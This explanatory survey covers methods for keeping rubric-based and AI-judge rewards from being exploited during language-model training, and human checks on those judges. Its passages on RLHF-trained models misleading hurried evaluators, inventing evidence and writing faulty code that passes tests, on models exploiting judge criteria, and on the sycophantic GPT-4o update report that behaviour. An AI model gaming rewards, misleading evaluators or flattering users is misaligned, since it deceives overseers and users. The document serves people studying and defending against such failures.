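The judge is a fixed copy of the model from before training. It compares stories in pairs on each criterion, and the reward is the win rate. This can work if the model identifies a better story more reliably than it writes one. When Qwen3-4B picked the best of several stories it had written, GPT-5.2 rated that story above a single unselected one more than half the time, and did so more often when Qwen3-4B had more stories to choose from.

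Three professional annotators then each made 500 comparisons between stories by the trained Qwen3-4B and stories by the original model. They preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time, and all three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs. This is good evidence that the stories improved, but it doesn't show how much the changing criteria contributed, because the annotators didn't see stories by a model trained on a fixed rubric.

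AI judges compared such models. The fiction column shows the win rate against the original model, as judged by GPT-5.2, and the medical column shows the improvement on HealthBench.

| Criteria | Judging method | Fiction | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | One story or answer at a time | 57.5% | +8.3% |
| Fixed | Pairs | 69.6% | Not reported |
| Added gradually | One story or answer at a time | 55.7% | +13.4% |
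| Added gradually | Pairs | 73.9% | +14.6% |

For fiction, most of the gain came from comparing stories in pairs, and about four more points came from adding criteria gradually. In medicine, most of the gain came from adding criteria gradually. Motwani and colleagues think this is because a judge can score a medical criterion, such as whether an answer lists the side effects of a treatment, without comparing two answers, while the clarity of a plot is more a matter of degree.

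Kenton and colleagues got the opposite result when they used pairwise comparisons. In their mathematics experiments, a solver exploited a pairwise judge sooner than a judge that scored single solutions, because the pairwise judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. The results may differ because many of those reasons, such as style and pacing, are part of what readers want from fiction but shouldn't count in mathematics. The two studies also used different models.

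The model trained with gradual criteria also kept improving for more than 1,000 steps, while the one trained with a fixed rubric levelled off within a few hundred. Its word choices stayed more varied. It retained 93% of its original entropy (a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens), compared with 73% for the fixed-rubric model. Adding a KL penalty removed almost all the improvement in fiction, leaving a win rate of 50.5%.

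With a full set of 13 criteria, the method needs 364 verdicts per prompt, because eight stories make 28 pairs. The results also depended on which AI judge measured them. On another creative-writing benchmark, GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model to the original 69.3% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.5 preferred it 59.2% of the time. Claude's rubric scores, however, were slightly lower for the trained model (40.0) than for the original (40.8).

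### Leaving out criteria at random

An easier way to change the reward is to ignore some of the rubric at each step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removed a new random selection of 30% or 50% of the criteria each time. All the answers to a prompt had to be scored on the same remaining criteria. Otherwise, one ferry story might lose marks for its ending while another wasn't judged on its ending at all, which would make the comparison within the group unfair.

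The method makes the reward less dependable for an answer that leads on only one criterion. Suppose story A scores 0.6 above its group's average on one criterion and matches the average on the rest, while story B scores 0.2 above average on each of three criteria. All criteria have equal weight, so both stories lead by 0.6. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both leads average 0.3, but their variance is

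f × (1 − f) × (sum of the squared leads on each criterion)

where f is the chance of leaving a criterion out. The standard deviation is 0.30 for story A and about 0.17 for story B. Training should therefore reinforce a trick that satisfies one criterion less steadily than a broad improvement. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have established that it explains their results.

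They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, the more expensive Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the model's answers to questions from a different dataset. These are its scores for the largest model, with 8 billion weights:

| Criteria left out | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
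|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Randomly omitting criteria helped mainly by slowing the decline, since the peaks were similar. In science, the model trained on the full rubric had lost 21.5 points from its peak by step 600, while the one trained without about half the criteria had lost 16.4, which is still a large loss. The researchers ran each condition once and measured quality with an AI judge, although the judge came from a different model family and played no part in training.

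Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria both reward a tidy structure and each has a 50% chance of being left out, at least one remains 75% of the time. The researchers therefore grouped similar criteria and omitted them together, which improved the results further in both subjects and at all three sizes. Leaving out too many criteria also made results worse. In medicine, removing 60% of them gave a slightly worse result than using them all.

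Random omission requires no extra calls to the judge, which still marks the whole rubric in one call. Motwani and colleagues tried a version of it for fiction. Replacing a fixed rubric with this version raised the trained model's win rate against the original from 57.5% to 65.7% on one benchmark but lowered it from 61.1% to 55.4% on another.

### Revising the rubric

Neither adding criteria nor leaving them out corrects a badly written one. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE: Contrastive Anchor-based Rubric Evolution*, had a judge revise the rubric throughout training. (The method for combining judges' scores that is also called CARE is unrelated.) Before training, GPT-4.1 writes a reference answer to each prompt. At each step, the judge compares the trained model's highest-scoring answer with the reference and does one of two things:

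- If the answer seems to have exploited a criterion, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a rule against the exploit. An answer that breaks one of these rules gets a reward of zero, however many other criteria it meets.
- If it finds no exploit, the judge identifies the most important difference in quality between the two answers and turns it into a new or sharper criterion.

For example, a rubric might require a ferry story to include a farewell, and the top-scoring story might meet that requirement with just the sentence "They said farewell." If the reference story has a full farewell scene, the judge could change the criterion to require a farewell that affects one of the characters. The judge may also base a new criterion on something the trained model did better than the reference, so the reference isn't meant to limit quality.

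The method focuses on the highest-scoring answer because that answer is the most likely to contain an exploit and gets the strongest reinforcement. It needs a reference for every prompt and an extra comparison for every group of answers. The references may also introduce GPT-4.1's preferences, since the judge looks for differences from that model's writing.

Li, Song and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B on about 9,000 prompts and used Gemini 3 Pro to compare the results with GPT-4.1's references. Among the methods they tested, CARE was the only one whose win rate kept rising for all 300 training steps. But 300 steps may be too few to reveal a slow failure, since models in the CHERRL experiments took more than 450 steps to start exploiting a bonus for self-praise.

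*Rubric Armor* tests and repairs rubrics before training. One model attacks a rubric by writing a bad answer that scores well, and another model repairs the rubric. An attack counts only if the answer gets full marks and a separate judge confirms that it has a serious fault. A repair counts only if it lowers that answer's score and a reviewing model finds that the valid criteria are still intact.

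In tests on pairs of answers where one was known to be better, the repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the strongest competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. Accuracy was 72.8% when the method's sample answers were not designed to exploit the rubric, so the deliberate search for exploits seems to matter.

Repairing a rubric in advance is simpler than changing it during training, and the developer can read the final version before using it. But this approach relies on the attacking model to predict what the trained model will eventually learn. Li, Song and colleagues revise their rubrics during training because a model's answers change in ways that are hard to predict.

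### When a safeguard moves the problem

Closing one loophole can also push a model towards another. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) examines models that write long answers from retrieved documents. Developers often want the documents to support each statement, so they reward statements that a checker can match to a source. The easiest way to earn this reward is to copy the source. If a user asks why a ferry service closed, a model could paste sentences from the company's annual report. Every statement would have support, but the user would still have to work out the explanation.

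Common defences against this "only move the hack", according to the paper. The penalised behaviour may disappear without the answers getting any better, so a developer who adds a penalty should also track other qualities, such as how much copied text an answer contains and how informative it is.

### Comparing the methods

The six methods address different errors, so a developer could combine some of them, for example by repairing a rubric before training and then leaving out some of its criteria at each step.

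| Method | Error it targets | Main extra cost | What measured the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Convincing wrong answers | Slower training and a critic to control | Correct answers in mathematics |
| RLAC | Specific errors that a tool can check | A critic and an outside checker | A factual checker and code benchmarks |
| Rubric Curriculum RL | Too much training on the same criteria | Up to 364 verdicts per prompt | Professional annotators and AI judges |
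| Rubric Dropout | Tricks that satisfy a single criterion | No extra judging | A stronger AI judge |
| CARE | Loopholes that appear during training | Reference answers and constant revision | AI judges and benchmarks |
| Rubric Armor | Gaps and vague wording in the rubric | Up to seven rounds of attack and repair per prompt | Labelled pairs of answers and benchmarks |

Debate has the clearest evidence of reducing reward hacking, because the researchers could compare the judge's verdicts with correct answers throughout training. That evidence covers only mathematics, where the critic's claims are easiest to test. For fiction, Rubric Curriculum RL has the strongest evidence of better results, because professional annotators preferred its stories. Much of that improvement probably came from comparing stories in pairs, which a developer can do without changing the criteria.

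The results for Rubric Dropout and CARE are harder to interpret because they depend on AI judges that may share errors with the judges used in training. But Rubric Dropout is the easiest to try, since it requires no extra judging and only a one-line change to the reward calculation. Users would still need to decide when to stop training, because answer quality eventually fell even with half the criteria missing.

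## Human feedback as a check on the judge

A developer who uses Rubric Dropout or CARE still has to decide when to stop training, and a second AI judge may share the first one's errors. Human readers provide evidence that doesn't come from a language model, but they read slowly, so the developer has to choose where to use them. People can help at four points, and they catch different errors at each.

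| What people do | Error this can catch | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Label texts to fit or calibrate the judge | A steady bias on texts like the labelled ones | A habit that appears later in training |
| Supply examples of expert writing | A judge that ranks the model's text above an expert's | Faults that the judge can't recognise even with better criteria |
| Rate samples during training | A rising score that readers don't confirm | Rare faults, and faults that take too long to find |
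| Audit outputs before release | Repeated habits, and problems nobody thought to measure | Problems that appear only after long use |

### Correcting many judge scores with a few labels

Suppose a judge accepts or rejects 10,000 stories about a ferry, and readers label a random 200 of them. The readers accept 50% of the 200, while the judge accepts 62% of the same stories, which is 12 points too high. If the judge accepts 60% of all 10,000, the corrected estimate of the share readers would accept is 60 − 12 = 48%.

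In its basic form, prediction-powered inference uses a small labelled set to measure the judge's systematic error and a large set of judge scores to reduce the random error (*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, 2026). A refined version gives the judge's scores less weight when the judge is less reliable.

The judge's scores add more when the judge is more accurate, and they add nothing if it guesses. Suppose half the stories are good, and the judge accepts 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. The 200 human labels alone would give the share of good stories to within about 7 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Adding the judge's scores would narrow that margin to about 5.5 points, as if readers had labelled 320 stories. If the judge were right 95% of the time on both kinds of story, the margin would be 3 points, equivalent to about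 1,050 human labels.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends a different correction, based on the judge's error rates:

corrected share = (accepted share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of good stories that the judge accepts, here 0.9, and specificity is the share of bad stories that it rejects, here 0.7. If the judge accepts 60% of the stories, the corrected share of good stories is 0.3/0.6, or 50%. This formula still works if the proportion of good stories changes, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. But dividing by 0.6 magnifies the noise in the labels. With 100 good and 100 bad stories labelled, the margin of error is about 9 points, which is wider than the margin from using the human labels alone.

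Skipping the correction can be even worse. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calculated 90% confidence intervals for the win rates of several models. When the judge was heavily biased, the intervals based on its raw scores never contained the true win rate, while the corrected intervals contained it about 90% of the time.

People also have to decide what counts as a bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tried removing the effect of length from a judge's rankings. On a set of summaries where human scores also rose with length, the correction lowered the judge's success rate at finding the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43. A developer who subtracts points for length without consulting readers may be penalizing something those readers value.

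### Why ratings must be fresh and blind

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* notes that labels collected before training may include few or no examples of what the model writes now. If 2% of the original stories end with the ferry's horn, a sample of 200 contains about four, too few to show that the judge overrates the ending. Once training has raised the share to 60%, a new sample of 200 contains about 120.

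*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting a judge's scores can make a comparison much less accurate if the correction assumes the same error rates for both models. Gemma 3's accuracy on biology questions was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5's, but the raw scores from the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval far from zero. The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Prediction-powered inference with labels for each model's own answers put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

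Fiedler compared two separate models, but training can also change a single model enough to shift a judge's error rates. It is therefore safest to use human labels of the current model's outputs.

Readers should also not know which version of the model wrote a text or how the judge scored it. People in the Princeton experiment favoured text with a human author's name on it, and a developer's own staff may favour the version they hope has improved. The developer should also shuffle the order of the texts. It can't use the same labels to correct the judge and to test whether the correction worked, so it has to set some aside for the test.

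The sample should be random if the aim is to estimate average quality. Readers can also study an extra sample of the highest-scoring outputs to look for exploits, but those ratings should be counted separately.

### How many comparisons a check needs

If readers compare the trained model's stories with the original model's, the number of comparisons needed is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / e²

where p is the expected win rate, e is the margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For a win rate near 50% and a margin of 5 points, n is 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.0025, or about 385.

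| Margin of error | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 97 |
| 5 points | 385 |
| 3 points | 1,068 |
| 2 points | 2,401 |

At five minutes a story, a reader would need about 64 hours to make 385 comparisons of two stories each. That is under 1% of the time needed to score every story in a training run like Ye and Benton's.

Detecting a change in the win rate takes more human comparisons than measuring it once. The difference between two checks of 385 comparisons each has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so a fall from 60% to 55% could be chance. Checks of this size can show that a judge's score no longer matches readers' preferences, but they can't identify the exact training step at which quality peaked.

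The formula also assumes that the comparisons are independent. Suppose the 385 comparisons cover only 77 prompts, with five for each, and results on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2. They then give about as much information as 385 / (1 + 4 × 0.2), or about 214, independent comparisons, and the margin grows to 6.7 points. Using one reader for everything causes a similar problem. Using many prompts and several readers is better than collecting more ratings on the same few stories.

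People have to read more outputs to find rarer faults. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least once, they have to read 299 outputs if it affects 1% of them, and about 3,000 if it affects 0.1%.

### Fitting the rubric to expert writing

A developer can avoid some of this work by using writing that experts have already published. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) at Meta took well-written academic papers, removed the abstract, introduction, related work or conclusion, and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol served as both writers and judges.

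When the judges compared the two versions in both orders, they preferred the model's section to the expert's in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which models wrote and judged. The researchers also had GPT-5.6 write instructions for generating a rubric for each section, and the model's version scored higher under those rubrics every time.

The rubrics tended to list the claims, methods and results of the whole paper. A section that squeezed in all of them scored well, and the expert's section lost points for details its author had deliberately left out.

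To fix this, the researchers revised the instructions for writing rubrics. In each round, they gave Kimi K2.6 the current instructions, the average gap between the scores of human and model texts, and the examples where the model's text had scored higher. Kimi K2.6 then proposed a revision meant to widen the gap in the human's favour. They told it to use real differences in quality, not superficial signs of authorship. A length limit kept it from adding ever more criteria.

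This took only seven rounds and 13 papers, five of which the researchers kept for validation. On those five, the average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 for the human sections and fell from 7.6 to 2.7 for sections by Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. The new rubrics rewarded selection and economy, and also reversed the original result for GPT-5.6 and Claude on test papers.

The method assumes that the expert's version is better. Li, Jin and colleagues did not have independent readers compare the human and model sections, so some of the judges' original preferences may have been right. But one result supports the assumption. Under the refitted rubrics, human sections from papers rated high in quality outscored GPT-5.6's by 1.39 points, while those from low-quality papers outscored them by only 0.37. If the rubrics only detected human authorship, there would be no obvious reason for the gap to be larger for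 better papers.

### Training on the refitted rubrics

The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B with GRPO on 2,244 missing sections from 561 papers. A much larger Qwen model applied the rubrics. After the first round of training, they fitted a second set of rubrics to the faults that remained in the trained model's writing, then trained on both sets. They kept a third set for testing, which GPT-5.6 applied in place of the training judge. Scores are scaled so that the human sections get 10.

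| Writer | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics (not used in training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After one round | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After two rounds | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |

The first round shows why one refit isn't enough. The model's score rose on the rubrics it trained on, fell sharply on the second set and did not change on the third. After another round, it recovered on the second set and improved on the third.

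Li, Jin and colleagues rank writers by their lowest score across the three sets. The trained model comes first with 9.6, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 9.4, but the two tie on the only rubrics not used in training.

They also trained the model to continue stories by writers such as Pulitzer and Nobel prize winners. With one round of refitting, its score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, above Claude Opus 5 at 6.8. However, this test used the same kind of rubrics as the training. On Wikipedia sections, the model's score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. The researchers suspect that the training judge was too weak to recognise good encyclopedia writing.

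The story rubric scores also did not reflect a clear change in style. Sentences averaged 17 words in the human passages, 13 in the original model's and 27 in the trained model's. When the researchers added a program that compared features such as sentence length with the human text, the average fell to 20 words and the rubric score stayed at 8.2.

A study of ordinary chatbot replies also supports refitting. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) trained a model on a reward that distinguishes its responses from human examples. The model scored 85.8% against an instruction-tuned model when the researchers kept updating the reward as the model changed, but only 58.1% when they froze the reward, because it learned to exploit length.

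### The human ratings behind the result

*Aligning Autoresearch* provides much less evidence from people. In blind comparisons, readers preferred the trained model's paper sections to the original model's by 16 to 2, and its story continuations by 19 to 1. The 95% confidence intervals for the win rates are about 67% to 97% for papers and 76% to 99% for stories. These 38 comparisons suggest a real preference, but they are too few to measure its size precisely.

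All the readers had co-written the study. For the academic sections, they judged continuations of their own papers, so they were experts on the content. But they also knew which faults their method was meant to remove, and they may have recognised its effects even without labels. Li, Jin and colleagues call both comparisons preliminary.

Raters also compared only the model's writing from before and after training. The ratings don't show whether readers prefer the experts' sections to GPT-5.6's, or whether the trained model writes better than Claude. The evidence for both claims still comes from AI judges. A stronger check would have outside readers compare all of these texts, with about 385 comparisons for each pair of writers.

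### When readers can't see the error

More ratings don't help if readers can't recognise a mistake. In the best-known experiment on this, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write computer programs, then measured how well people could assess the results. Evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

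RLHF raised the share of outputs that people accepted by 6 to 14 percentage points, but correctness barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model made for the task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with a general one. On programming, it rose by 18.3 points. The trained models invented evidence for wrong answers and wrote faulty programs that still passed the simple tests people tried.

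Later work has weakened this result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the set-up had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions had no answer in the remaining text. The reward model never saw the story. Under those conditions, a model can learn to give answers that sound right, but not to answer correctly.

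They repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer Llama model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy hardly improved, though the reward still didn't rise at the expense of accuracy. The original researchers defend these limits as realistic, since people often judge answers without reading everything the answers are based on.

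The critics tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human part of the study, so they haven't shown that the effect is absent elsewhere. But the experiment is now weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It better supports a narrower concern, that rewarding plausibility alone can produce errors that hurried readers miss. A reader who sees only one chapter of a novel also can't tell whether its ending contradicts an earlier chapter.

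*Machine Bullshit* (2025) similarly reports that after RLHF, evaluators gave perfect ratings to more than 80% of responses, an increase of 48%. The model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading.

Some ratings may also carry little information. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer questions they have no settled opinion on. In two datasets of human feedback, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Such inconsistency is a different problem from the honest disagreement between trained and general readers, and a developer can look for it by showing each reader some texts twice.

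Expert ratings are hard to repeat as well. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of executives' decisions, points out that another group of evaluators would produce different numbers, and that researchers lose access to particular experts over time. A check during training therefore needs some of the same readers, or at least some of the same texts, each time, because the effect of changing readers can otherwise be mistaken for a change in the model.

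### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

The clearest case of human feedback failing in a released product is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the model became noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the new reward and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and, as with the goblins, does not report an experiment that isolates the cause.

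OpenAI's standard tests gave good results, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style. No test before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the positive results against the unease of a few testers and released the update.

The A/B test was unlikely to settle the question. Its measures included thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences, so it partly measured the same reactions that training had rewarded. A model that had learned to please users would therefore pass. There were fewer expert testers, but their judgement was more independent of the reward.

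The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had seen enough to change the model's instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the earlier version.

OpenAI then committed to treating problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. It also began to add tests for sycophancy, planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, and proposed an optional early-access stage. In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had also promised more ways for users to give feedback before a release. More feedback of the same kind would not have fixed this problem, because the users who tried the update had liked it.

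### Noticing when judge and human scores diverge

A developer could combine these checks in the following procedure:

1. Set aside prompts that training never uses, and decide in advance how large a gap between the judge and readers will pause the run.
2. Every 100 steps or so, have the current model write a story for each of these prompts, and pair it with one by the original model.
3. Have readers choose the better story in each pair without knowing which model wrote it, and have the judge compare the same pairs.
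4. Subtract the readers' win rate for the current model from the judge's. Pause training if the gap has grown by more than chance would explain.
5. Compare recent high-scoring stories with earlier ones to find out what changed.
6. Return to the version that readers liked best, correct the judge or rubric with some of the new labels, and test the correction on the rest.
7. Before release, have experts read many outputs side by side, and give them the authority to stop the launch.

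Suppose each check uses 385 pairs and gives these results:

| Training step | Judge's win rate | Readers' win rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 58% | 2 points |
| 300 | 75% | 57% | 18 points |

If the judge and the readers disagree on 40% of pairs, each gap has a margin of error of about 6 points. The 16-point increase has a margin of about 9, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The judge's ratings show rapid progress between the two checks, but readers see none. A gap that stayed at 18 points would be less worrying, because a constant error would not necessarily change which stories training reinforces.

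Frequent checks will sometimes raise a false alarm. With ten independent checks at 95% confidence, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. The developer should therefore confirm a warning with a second sample before abandoning a run.

Researchers have tested several of these steps separately. The statistical corrections work in simulations and on benchmarks with known answers, as long as the judge is reasonably good and the labels match the model. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) reports that frequent audits curb "rent", its term for proxy reward that a more trusted reward does not support. In six training runs with biases that the researchers had planted, the AI agent built for the CHERRL experiments found when a habit began to spread.

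*PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that compares a judge's recent scores with human ratings and rewrites the judge's prompt when the average error passes a threshold. On customer-service conversations, repeated rewriting could restore agreement after the mix of conversations changed, but no single method or schedule worked best everywhere. The human ratings were already on file, so the system got them immediately and at no cost. Agreement also fell because the conversations changed, whereas training a model on a judge's scores pushes the model toward answers that exploit the judge's weak points.

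*Aligning Autoresearch* supports refitting the rubric to the current model, but its evidence comes mostly from AI judges. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI adopted a rule that experts' concerns can block a launch, but its account includes no test of how often the rule would catch a problem or stop a good release.

None of these studies ran the whole procedure with human readers during training. CHERRL would be a good place to try it, because researchers could plant a bias in the judge without telling the readers what it is, then see whether the readers' win rate diverges from the judge's before most of the model's outputs exploit the bias.
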